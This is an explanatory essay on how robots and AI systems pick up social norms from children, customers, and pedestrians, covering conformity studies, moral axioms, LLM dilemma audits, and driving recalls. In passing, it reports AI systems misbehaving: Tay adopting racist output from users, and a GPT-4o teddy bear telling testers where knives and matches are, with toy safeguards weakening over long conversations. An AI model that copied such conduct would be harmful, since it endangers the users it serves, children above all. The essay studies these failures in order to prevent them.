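Sixty adults took the test alone, with three people who were in on the experiment, or with three small humanoid robots. The people made them less accurate in the 12 misleading rounds, but the robots had no significant effect. Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. In the misleading rounds, the children with robots did worse than those who were alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. The 74% is a share of wrong answers,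 not of children, and random errors would have matched the robots about half the time because there were two wrong lines to choose from. In the six rounds where the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than those who were alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

The children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but point out that robots outside the laboratory will also belong to someone. A school's robot would have the school's authority behind it.

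The experiment didn't test any children alongside other children, so it can't show whether robots exert more or less pressure than classmates. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites a study in which 85% of children aged three to five, and 42% of those aged six to eight, deferred to a majority of three classmates. It also cites evidence that four-year-olds conform more when they answer aloud than when they point in private. Some of the children tested with robots may therefore have known the right answer but given a different one.

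Older pupils can also give in to a robot that argues for a wrong answer. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports a study in which 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot with an animated face. All of them had already produced evidence for the correct solution when the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students agreed with the robot at once, eleven agreed after a debate, and eight never agreed. The study had no comparison group, so a human partner with the same arguments might have persuaded just as many. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that robots should signal when they are unsure of their information.

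People may conform differently on norms than on factual questions, such as those about lines and geometry. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists one study in which people conformed more on social norms and decency than on moral norms, and another that found strong conformity on moral dilemmas. Both studies concern human groups. If the first result holds for children with robots, a badly behaved robot would harm children's table manners more than their moral views, such as those on hitting.

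### A question that sounds like consent

A robot can make bad conduct seem acceptable without defending it, simply by asking a clarifying question. Suppose a pupil tells a robot to tip out a classmate's bag, and the robot asks, "Do you mean the blue bag or the red one?" The robot may only be trying to identify the object, but its question suggests that it would tip out either bag.

*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (Wen and Williams, 2022) draws on experiments in which Jackson and Williams tested the effect of a robot's clarifying questions. After a robot asked for clarification of an immoral command, people misjudged what it was willing to do and saw the norm against the action as weaker in that situation. The robot asks because its software tries to resolve ambiguous words before it checks the command against norms. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic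 Clarification Requests* (2020) addresses this fault and warns that other parts of a robot's language software may bypass its moral reasoning in the same way.

The participants were adults, yet adults resisted Vollmer's robots. One possible reason for the difference is that people can see for themselves how long a line is, while whether an action is acceptable depends partly on what others accept. If a robot seems willing to do something, that is weak evidence that the action is allowed. Children have less evidence from other sources to weigh against it, so they might be affected more, though that needs testing.

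The robot could refuse and explain why. It then has to decide how firmly to object, and people think less of a robot whose rebuke is much harsher or milder than the offence deserves. Wen and Williams propose a deliberately simple formula for the value of a rebuke:

U = Σ (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S_c|) − Σ I(Oᵢ, v) · F(v, A)

Both sums run over everyone who hears the rebuke, including the offender. Sₐ is how serious the offence really is, Sᵢ is how serious listener i thinks it is, and S_c is how serious the robot makes it sound. The first sum therefore measures how far the rebuke corrects people's views. In the second, F is how much the remark A embarrasses the offender v, and I is how much v cares about looking good to each listener.

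Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leo has mocked a classmate's reading. The offence has a seriousness of 0.6, but Leo puts it at 0.2. The robot describes it accurately, with an embarrassment of 0.3 and an importance of 0.5 for each listener. If it speaks to Leo alone, the value is (0.6 − 0.2) − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25. If ten classmates who already know how serious the offence was are also listening, the value falls to −1.25, because they learn nothing and each subtracts another 0.15. The robot should therefore take Leo aside, as a good teacher probably would.

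Wen and Williams list what the formula leaves out. Embarrassment probably doesn't double when the audience doubles. The child whom Leo mocked may want somebody to object, or may hate having a robot speak for him. A little shame might help Leo, but a robot that treated shame as a benefit could start looking for chances to humiliate people. They also add a penalty for misstating how serious an offence is, which might be larger for a teacher robot than for a tour guide. They worry too about robots that police norms, which in a school could mean a robot that listens in the playground and reports what it hears.

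### Tay and hostile pupils

Children may also teach a robot bad behavior on purpose. The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the people who wrote to it. Olson (2025) recounts in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that Tay was fun and engaging at first, soon became misogynistic and racist, and was offline within a day.

Tay shows what can happen when a system learns from whatever its users say and has no independent standard for rejecting any of it. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Tay was open to anyone on the internet, including people who had organised to corrupt it, while a classroom robot would meet perhaps 30 children whom a teacher knows by name. Users could also tell Tay to repeat what they wrote, which produced some of its worst messages, and a program that repeats an insult hasn't necessarily learned a norm.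 But Tay could only write, whereas a robot that had learned from a group of bullies that one boy doesn't get a turn could exclude him every day without anyone outside the room seeing it.

Children can teach a robot such a lesson without being hostile. If most of a class laughs when the robot ignores him, the laughter is a social reward, even though many of the same children would say that leaving someone out is wrong.

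### Axioms that teaching can't change

As a defence, Olson proposes giving the system a few moral axioms that no teacher can alter. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) lays the groundwork by describing a program that learns norms from plain English sentences. The program stores descriptive and injunctive norms separately, so a robot built this way could learn that pupils often copy homework without concluding that copying is allowed.

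That separation doesn't help if people say the wrong thing. Olson argues that a system that learns only from what people tell it is right by luck, because other teachers would have taught it the opposite just as firmly. His program therefore first tries to derive a verdict on a proposed norm from its axioms and general knowledge. If harming people is forbidden and hitting someone harms them, then hitting is forbidden, whatever the teachers say. The program adopts the view of the people around it only when the axioms give no verdict.

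Six of the seven axioms prohibit harming someone, lying, breaking an agreement, acting unfairly, encroaching on a person's freedom and keeping a person from resources they need. The seventh is an obligation to help.

Olson tested them on 109 norms taken from studies of children's moral development. Of these, 34 were moral norms, such as not hitting people, and 75 were conventions, such as not eating with one's fingers. He first taught the program the normal versions and then an "Inverted World" in which every verdict was reversed, so that hitting people was obligatory.

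| Taught the Inverted World | Moral norms judged correctly | Reversed conventions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without axioms | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |
| With axioms | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |

With the axioms, the program rejected most of the immoral lessons and still learned almost all the strange manners, such as slurping soup straight from the bowl. The only convention it didn't reverse was the rule against talking back to a teacher, because it had linked talking back to harm.

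All six moral failures involved the obligation to help. The program got only one of the seven norms based on that obligation right, but all 27 of those based on a prohibition. In the logic it uses, a ban on harm covers every specific way of harming someone, but a general duty to help doesn't imply that any particular act of help is required. So a class could teach the program not to help someone who is injured, and the axioms wouldn't prevent it. Olson suggests adding more specific obligations, such as helping anyone who is unconscious, or having the program work out what harm would result from doing nothing.

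The test also somewhat favoured the axioms. The same research inspired the axioms and supplied the test items, and where studies disagreed on whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson relabelled it to fit the axioms. He also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's general knowledge. The program answered queries in a formal language, so it never had to detect that one child was hurting another.

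One could object that the axioms are also just someone's teaching, given a higher status than everyone else's. Olson concedes some truth in this. He replies that the axioms are few and abstract, so they depend less on the outlook of one society, particularly if the people who write them choose as if they didn't know their own place in that society. He admits that this may not defeat the objection.

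Few parents would reject a ban on harm, so they are more likely to disagree about how to apply it. A teacher encroaches on a child's freedom by keeping the child in at break or shutting the school gate. A strict ban on lying could stop a robot from playing pirates or keeping a birthday present secret. Whoever writes the general knowledge that connects such cases to the axioms has as much influence as whoever chose the axioms. In a school, it would be reasonable to publish both the axioms and this knowledge and let parents and teachers challenge them. Even so, an imperfect ban on harm seems much safer than letting a class of eight-year-olds decide whether a robot may cause harm.

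### Toys and classroom robots in 2025 and 2026

The toys now on sale can behave badly even without bad teaching. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes with them. FoloToy stopped selling it and OpenAI cut off the company's access, but the bear was on sale again within weeks. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill for a four-year ban on toys with built-in chatbots.

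A toy of this kind gets its norms from the text its language model was trained on and from its maker's instructions. It may store a child's name or favourite game, but that is different from learning a norm from her. PIRG also found that toys' safeguards weakened in longer conversations. A toy's behaviour could therefore change over an afternoon without anyone teaching it anything, and a short test before sale could easily miss the change. Moral axioms like Olson's might help here too if the toy checked each reply against them before speaking, but the check would first have to count telling a four-year-old where the matches are as harming him.

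Classroom robots in recent studies don't seem to learn norms from children either. JD learned French answers, and the Furhat followed a plan the researchers had set in advance. For *Yeah, I Can Play That*, Eggers and Sievers (2026) took Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, to a daycare centre in Lübeck to make music with children aged three to six. They designed it as a companion that doesn't judge the children, and they adopted the principle that a child must be free to withdraw. They also think no robot should work in a kindergarten unless human experts monitor what it does and how it affects the children, which is monitoring that a toy in a bedroom doesn't get.

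### Slow effects and partial consent

A child's norms change over months and years, but the studies are short. Vollmer and colleagues measured conformity on the spot, and Eggers and Sievers visited the daycare centre twice and haven't yet analysed their observations systematically. Tarakli's final test came two weeks after the lesson, a long gap for this field. None of these studies could show whether a child who has spent a year with a robot that never objects to rudeness becomes ruder. Even in a longer trial, it would be hard to separate the robot's influence from that of friends, parents, television and getting older.

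Ethics also limits experiments on harmful influence. Researchers can have a robot give children a wrong answer about the length of a line and explain afterwards, but they can't reasonably have it spend a school year weakening children's objection to bullying to measure the effect.

Parents consented for their children in all three of these studies, and Tarakli also asked the pupils for their agreement on the day. An eight-year-old can understand that she will teach a robot French and can say no, but she can hardly judge whether she wants a machine to influence her sense of fairness. Her parents may not know enough to judge it for her. Refusing is also awkward in a classroom when everyone else is playing with the robot. Friends who visit and play with a child's talking toy usually haven't been asked, and neither have their parents.

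A school could still check for some of these effects. In the questionnaires behind Olson's test, children typically say that hitting would be wrong even if an authority allowed it, but that breaking a convention would be all right if an authority allowed it. A researcher could ask them whether it would be all right to hit someone if the robot said so. If more children said yes after a term with the robot than in a similar class without one, the school should remove the robot. The children should answer in private, with the robot out of the room, because they conform much more in public.

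The robot needs its own test. Before each term, staff could spend a day deliberately teaching a copy of it bad lessons, including some about leaving a particular child out, and then check how it shares out turns. Olson's results suggest adding situations that call for action, such as fetching a teacher for a child who has fallen, because his axioms failed to protect lessons of that kind.

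## Shops, hotels and stations: whom to serve first and by whose customs

Few customers see a service robot often enough to teach it anything. A hotel guest may deal with one for two minutes, and if it calls her by her first name and she dislikes that, she will probably say nothing. Nurses, relatives and teachers, by contrast, can correct a robot for months. Customers also have no authority over one another, and they come from many places, so two people at the same desk may disagree about how to queue. The business that owns the robot is the obvious teacher, though it may care more about some customers than others.

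Most mistakes in such places delay someone by a few minutes or embarrass them, but in a fire, someone could die because of the order in which a robot helps people.

### Three questions in every room

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had Pepper, a humanoid robot, ask about the norms of each place it entered. They drove it to ten locations at Pennsylvania State University: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. A robot that moves between a ticket hall, a café and a waiting room would also have to learn each place's norms, though the study included no shops or hotels.

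At each location Pepper turned its head and filmed. An image-recognition network converted each frame into a list of numbers, and the program grouped similar frames and stored the average of each group. When new frames were far from every stored average, Pepper reported that the place belonged to a new category. Otherwise it named the category. It was right about four of the five locations from new categories and four of the five from known ones. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so a wrong guess never made Pepper store norms under the wrong category.

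Neural networks tend to forget what they have learned when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Pepper deleted its film but kept the averages and a measure of the spread around each. It used these to generate artificial examples of the old places and mixed them into its training on each new place, so that it could still recognise a library after learning about kitchens.

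Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular action was allowed there, which took about ten seconds in all. Its six actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking around. It stored the answers as belief intervals, using the mathematics of Sarathy and colleagues. For talking quietly, the answer was no in one library and yes in the other, which moved the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

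Pepper, unlike Sarathy and colleagues' simulated agent, treated the first answer as certain. This did no harm in the experiment, because the experimenter supplied every answer, based on earlier norm studies. In a station, the first answer might come from a teenager who tells the robot to shout in the waiting room as a prank. Ayub and Wagner say they assumed the answers were correct. They left acting on the norms to future work, so Pepper only recorded them.

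One recorded norm was that watching, meaning capturing images, is not permissible in a bathroom. But Pepper had to capture images of a room to recognize it as a bathroom. A robot in a hotel, or in a shop with changing rooms, needs to know that filming is prohibited in a room before it enters, and a floor plan would be a better source for this than asking.

### Language models that choose whom to help

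Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked whom a robot would help first if a language model made its decisions. In one of their nine dilemmas, a hotel fills with smoke, and the robot can clear a corridor for three guests in wheelchairs or a different corridor for one. In another, a public kiosk has time to renew benefits for only one person, either a young adult recovering from an accident or an older adult with a degenerative condition. In a third, a station kiosk can rebook only one ticket, for a national celebrity or an ordinary traveller. The other six are set in care and education, and include a rehabilitation session that can go to a chief executive or a homeless patient. The model must choose each time, and whoever misses out suffers roughly the same harm.

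In April 2025, GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite received the dilemmas as text, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The test involved no robots and produced 57,600 choices, using four kinds of prompt and 100 answers to each version.

To judge the choices, Ng and Kasneci needed to know what people in each country prefer. They used data from the website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), where 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars. Visitors typically saw a car with failed brakes and chose whether it should swerve and kill one group of people or stay on course and kill another. In all 130 countries with enough data, people on average preferred to spare the larger group, the young and those of higher status. The strength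 of each preference varied between countries, and Ng and Kasneci use scores from 0, where it is weakest, to 1, where it is strongest.

| Preference for sparing | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's 0.00 doesn't mean indifference. People there were still 37 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one.

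A model "tracks the gradient" if its choices put the countries in the same order as these scores. Suppose it rescues the three hotel guests in 100% of the American runs, 90% of the Mexican, 95% of the Chinese and 60% of the Japanese (invented figures). Of the six possible pairs of countries, five are in the right order and one, Mexico and China, is reversed. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect order gives 1 and a fully reversed one gives −1. A model that always rescues the three guests has six ties and a τ of 0.

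### What the models chose

Across all the dilemmas, τ was 0.086, so the models' choices had almost no relation to the differences between countries. Mistral Large had the highest τ, at 0.315, and the DeepSeek model's was slightly below zero. Choices between a larger and a smaller group varied least. In the hotel fire, 69% of the results showed no relation in either direction, compared with 23% for a therapy session in a dementia home.

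In the status dilemmas, GPT-4o nearly always favoured the homeless patient over the chief executive, but it gave the ticket to the celebrity all 100 times in 14 of the 16 versions of the ticket dilemma. In the American status dilemmas, the DeepSeek model chose the higher-status person 3% of the time on average, and Gemini did so 90% of the time. A station that bought a robot could therefore be unknowingly deciding whether famous people get the last ticket.

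Ng and Kasneci also report that the models were calibrated nearly twice as well for the United States and Mexico as for China and Japan. They count a result as well calibrated if it agrees with the Moral Machine order in more comparisons with other countries than it contradicts, and if the model chooses, at least half the time, the group that people generally prefer. The table separates the results that met both conditions from those that met only the first.

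| Setting | Right order, preferred group chosen at least half the time | Right order, preferred group chosen less than half the time | All results in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 31% | 8% | 39% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 32% | 8% | 40% |
| China, Chinese | 19% | 18% | 37% |
| Japan, Japanese | 17% | 27% | 44% |

The last column, which adds up their figures, shows almost no gap, and Japan comes out ahead. The scoring seems to explain part of the difference. For a country with a strong preference, the model can meet both conditions by picking the preferred group every time, as long as it picks that group less often elsewhere. For a country with a weak preference, the model has to pick that group less often than elsewhere but still at least half the time, which is a narrower range. Ng and Kasneci note that much of the apparent success in English and Spanish comes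 from a fixed rule that happens to fit. Still, the Chinese and Japanese results contain more reversed orders (28% and 24%) than those for the United States (16%) and Mexico (11%). The weakness is therefore real, but "nearly twice" probably overstates it.

### Telling a model where it is

A deployer can't easily retrain a language model but can change its instructions, so the audit compared four kinds of prompt. The plain dilemma gave a τ of 0.051. Adding that the robot was in, say, Japan and should reflect local values made no difference overall. Asking the model to reason step by step as well lowered τ to −0.079, and the resulting order was often wrong. The choices did become less rigid, as the share of results in which a model gave the same answer all 100 times fell from 59% with the plain dilemma to 27%.

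The fourth prompt, which added a description of what people in the country tend to prefer and when they might make an exception, raised τ to 0.319. This is less impressive because the descriptions were written to match the Moral Machine scores, so the prompt contained much of the answer. Ng and Kasneci reply that the gains were too uneven for this to explain them. GPT-4o didn't improve at all, and tracking in the choices between many and few fell from 46% to 25%. But this shows only that models sometimes fail to use a hint, and the gains elsewhere could still come from it. A hotel that knows its guests' priorities well enough to write such a prompt could also write them as rules.

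The order of the options is another weak point. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear to prefer them. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, but subtracting the same amount from every result could hardly have changed the order of the countries, and it hardly did. The check can't detect a model that favours the first option more in Spanish than in Japanese. Detecting that would require rerunning the test with the options swapped.

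Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to a robot bought today. Auditors can apply the method to any model, and could swap the options in the next audit.

### Should a queue follow the rules of a car crash?

The audit depends on whether preferences about whom a car should kill carry over to whom a kiosk should serve, and Ng and Kasneci accept that they can't verify this. They argue that they transfer only the ranking of countries, not the size of any preference, and that a crash and a queue both force a choice between people when there isn't enough help for everyone. That seems plausible for the number of people. It is less convincing for age, since someone who would spare a child in a crash may well give an older person a seat or a place in the queue as a common courtesy. The models' choices varied in a similar way. In Chinese, they strongly favoured the child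 over the grandparent in 14 of 16 versions of the care dilemma, but leaned towards the older adult in 13 of 16 versions of the kiosk dilemma.

Even if the rankings do carry over, it isn't obvious that a robot should reproduce them. Japan's 37-point gap means that about 69% of choices favoured the larger group and 31% the smaller. Matching these percentages would mean that a robot in a Tokyo hotel rescued the smaller group in 31 fires out of 100. If most people in every country would rescue the larger group, a robot that always does so is doing what most people want. Ng and Kasneci partly agree, and write that a model blind to culture isn't necessarily wrong, but they worry that one fixed rule, repeated thousands of times, always puts the same minority last. A better remedy than matching the percentages might be to let the robot consider more reasons, such as who has been waiting longest or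 who is closest to the smoke, because two travellers with the same problem can reasonably expect the same answer.

Status raises a different objection, which is that a preference can be popular without being a norm. Few people demand that others give up their tickets to celebrities. Many countries also have laws against some kinds of unequal treatment. The ethics commission that drew up Germany's 2017 rules for automated driving rejected distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with this rule, and say that policymakers needn't follow public opinion. Ng and Kasneci agree. They describe their scores as a record of tendencies that may reflect existing power within a country, and leave it to deployers and regulators to decide when rights should override them.

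The preference may also be partly due to how the question was asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. A later study reworded the "treat equally" option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and 84.7% still wanted the car to ignore status.

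Awad and colleagues objected that "treat equally" is a flattering description of a policy that also means killing children and old people indiscriminately. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they also released data from an optional page on the Moral Machine site, where visitors could set a slider for each preference. These answers favoured unequal treatment. But each slider started at a position matching the visitor's earlier forced choices, so anyone who didn't move it repeated those choices.

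Bigman and Gray's point seems stronger for service robots than for cars. A car with failed brakes can't take turns, but a kiosk can serve whoever came first or draw lots. The audit left out both options, so it can't show whether a model would have chosen them. A business could test its robot by sending pairs of people who make the same request at the same time but differ in age, accent or dress. If the robot keeps serving the man in the suit first, somebody should remove that bias, even if most customers share it.

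### Children in a shopping centre

A robot that learned from the public would also learn from people who treat it badly. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, studied such treatment in a Japanese shopping centre, where children persistently blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. They built a statistical model to estimate when abuse was likely, based on how long an interaction has lasted, how crowded the place is and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres (IEEE Spectrum, *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*). When the estimated risk is high, the robot changes course and heads for taller people, who are probably adults. In trials in the shopping centre, this reduced the abuse.

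The robot used data about people to protect itself, but it didn't learn a norm. If it had learned from the people around it, the result would have depended on which signal it used. A robot with the need for company that Rolf, Crook and Steil propose might have counted the episodes as a success, because the children gathered round, laughed and stayed. A robot that copied common behaviour could have learned to greet people in a shopping centre by blocking their way. One that treated each kick as a penalty might have learned to avoid all children, including a lost child who needed help.

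Unlike some of Tay's users, these children weren't trying to corrupt a machine. In a follow-up study, researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had abused the robot. Most described it as more like a human than a machine, and many had wanted to see how it would react. They may have known that one doesn't kick people, so their conduct was a poor guide even to their own norms. Adults can mislead a robot in the same way. According to Spectrum, the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it.

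Because height is a crude sign of danger, the escape behaviour can send the robot away from a polite group of eight-year-olds and towards a short-tempered adult. A shopping centre's managers might accept that for a robot that hands out leaflets. If the robot is also meant to help visitors, a written rule should make it stay, or call a member of staff, when a child asks for help.

### The client and the people outside

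A shop's owner and customers both want the customers there, but a security robot may watch people whom its client would prefer to see leave. In November 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, began using a K5 robot to patrol its car park and the pavements around its building. The K5 has cameras and is made by the Californian company Knightscope. The charity had had break-ins, and people were camping outside. Its president, Jennifer Scarlett, told the *San Francisco Business Times* that there were fewer tents and car break-ins after the patrols began, though she wasn't certain that the robot was the cause. She also said that some people setting up a camp had put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

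The city ordered the charity to keep the robot off the pavement unless it had a permit, or face a fine of up to $1,000 a day. After a public outcry, the charity ended the trial.

The K5 patrolled a set route, and nothing in the accounts of the trial suggests that it learned norms. If it had, its teachers would have contradicted each other. The charity saw a norm against camping beside its building as protection for staff and visitors, while the people in the tents thought the pavement was open to everyone and the robot was wrong to film them where they slept. A learning robot could have treated the barbecue sauce as negative feedback. But if it had weighted feedback by who paid for it, it would have ignored the people with the most to lose and counted each tent that disappeared as a success.

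In this case a third party with legal authority over the pavement settled the matter, using a rule unrelated to what the robot knew or had learned. A shopping centre is harder, because the owner may set the rules in a place that the public uses like a street. If a patrol robot learned whom to follow by watching the guards, it would also learn their suspicions, including any about teenagers or people in shabby clothes. The owner would be unlikely to notice, since owners mostly check whether the robot completes its rounds and reports break-ins. An outsider would have to compare the people the robot followed with everyone in the building, and the people it followed should be able to see the result.

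## Pavements and roads: learning from what people do

People seldom tell a robot how to move along a street, but it can learn from how they move. For years, researchers have trained robots that move at walking speed on recordings of people's paths, such as when someone steps aside for a pram or waits at a kerb. The people recorded mostly don't know that robots will learn from them, and the robots pick up their bad habits as well as their manners. Such habits could kill a child on a road, whereas on a pavement they usually just make someone sidestep.

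### Copying an operator

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a crowd by remote control while the robot records what its sensors detect and what the person does. A program then learns to copy the person's action whenever the sensors detect something similar.

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, recorded 8.7 hours of such driving with one wheeled robot and one legged robot, on 138 journeys totalling 25 miles. They used the recordings to train a robot to imitate the operators, then tested it in two kinds of encounter with people. Participants found it safer and more socially compliant than a standard navigation program, though that program was basic and easy to beat. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell which operator had steered each journey, and concluded from the results that there is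 more than one polite way to move through a crowd.

If half the operators pass an oncoming pedestrian on the left and half on the right, a program that learns to copy them by minimising its average error will steer between the two, straight at the pedestrian. Small errors also build up, because they take the robot into positions that no careful operator was ever in, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

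### Inferring what walkers want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards or costs that would explain people's actions. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) used it in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model how pedestrians cooperate to get past each other. Their model gives a probability to each discrete choice, such as going left or right, and separately describes how much people's paths vary within that choice. It can therefore represent two good ways round a person without averaging them into a path that would hit the person.

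A common version of the method assumes that people usually take the path with the lowest cost, but not always:

P(path) = e^(−C(path)) / Σ e^(−C)

The sum covers all the available paths. Let the cost C be a for every second of walking, plus b if the path brushes past somebody. In an invented example, 73% of walkers in an empty hall take a ten-second route and 27% take a twelve-second one. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the two extra seconds add 1 to C, and a is 0.5. When someone stands on the shorter route, only 20% still take it. The logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.4, so b − 2a = 1.4, and b is 2.4. Since b/a is 4.8, these walkers will apparently accept a delay of almost five seconds to avoid brushing past a person.

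A robot can apply these costs in a hall where nobody has recorded anything. If the detour there takes ten extra seconds, its cost is 5, and the model predicts that 93% of walkers would squeeze past. A robot that always picks the lowest-cost path would do the same. That may be the wrong choice for a robot, because people may tolerate a brush with a stranger's coat but not with a heavy machine, and human walkers can't demonstrate how a machine ought to behave.

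As with the ward robot's reward function, the designers choose the features. If they don't include one for walking sticks, the robot can't learn that people give more room to someone using one. *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, by Fahad, Chen and Guo, replaces the simple sum with a deep neural network, trained on a large open collection of pedestrian tracks from an uncontrolled setting. The network can capture more complicated preferences, but an inspector can no longer read off how heavily it penalises closeness.

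Better methods don't make up for inadequate data. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, a survey from December 2025, finds that real-world datasets lack scale and variety of social interactions, while artificial ones lack realism. It concludes that no existing dataset fully supports using deep reinforcement learning to train a robot's social navigation from start to finish.

### What vision-language models make of a crowd

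A vision-language model might fill some of these gaps with what it has learned from text and images. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models understand a crowd well enough to be useful. They took 60 scenes from SCAND, each 2.5 seconds long and with an average of 6.65 people, and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions concern where people are and how they move, and others concern how people and the robot affect each other. They gave the models the camera pictures and a view from above, with a numbered dot on each pedestrian.

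At least five people answered the questions for each scene. A model's score is the average share of people who gave the same answer as the model. If four out of five say that a pedestrian is giving way to the robot, "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" scores 0.2, so even the best possible answer scores less than 1 when people disagree.

| Who answered | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
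| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Munje and colleagues stress that every model did worse than the rules and the human consensus. But the consensus is by definition the highest possible score, and o4-mini agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Doing worse than the rules is more damaging, because the rules were a short program that worked from the pedestrians' tracked positions. Much of what the questions test may therefore be geometry. The models often failed in dense crowds, even on questions where people mostly agreed.

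Newer models have replaced all five, and their successors may well score higher. Speed is a separate obstacle. Munje and colleagues consider reasoning models such as o4-mini too demanding to run in real time on a robot. If a robot takes four seconds to work out that a couple wants to stay together, it may already have driven between them. A June 2026 survey, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, still describes the task in its subtitle as bridging semantic reasoning and low-level control.

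### A stop sign that most drivers ignore

Drivers' habits, unlike most pedestrians' habits, are often harmful to copy. Suppose a program learns to drive from 100 recordings of a quiet crossing with a stop sign. Fifteen drivers stop, 80 roll through at 5 kilometres an hour, and five drive through at 30 (these figures are also invented). A program that copies the most common action will always roll. One that minimises its squared error will aim for the average speed, 5.5 kilometres an hour, and will never stop either. One that reproduces the whole range of behaviour will stop 15 times in 100. One that uses inverse reinforcement learning will infer that drivers get about 1.7 more reward from rolling than from a full stop, the logarithm of 80/15, and will plan accordingly.

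Each of these programs has learned the descriptive norm and breaks the injunctive one, which appears in the data only as a minority habit. More recordings of the same crossing would only reinforce what the programs have learned. The rule is still the law, even if one could argue that it is hardly a working norm when 85% of drivers ignore it. A blind pedestrian who relies on it can't check whether the driver has slowed down enough. The developer could train the program only on the 15 drivers who stopped, or have a written rule override whatever it learns, but either approach requires someone to know the rule already.

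Tesla programmed the same behaviour into its cars rather than having them learn it by imitation. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could let them roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The feature had a speed limit and a list of conditions, such as detecting no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the crossing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue, but the company removed the feature with a software update after talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator.

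The recall is therefore evidence about what a regulator will accept, but not about what happens when a car learns from drivers. A car that had learned to roll through stop signs would be harder to correct, because there would be no feature to switch off.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and in Texas they must stay stopped until the signals end. Some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped and then drove on. In Atlanta in September 2025, according to NHTSA, one pulled around the front of a bus and passed close to children getting off. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter about a car that passed while a student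 was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the road. Stopping for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible norms, but the software wrongly gave priority to the second. Waymo designed the features, and the report does not describe the cars learning anything from other drivers.

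The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo updated them all between 5 and 17 November and reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Austin still counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in December, and two or three more violations followed. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused.

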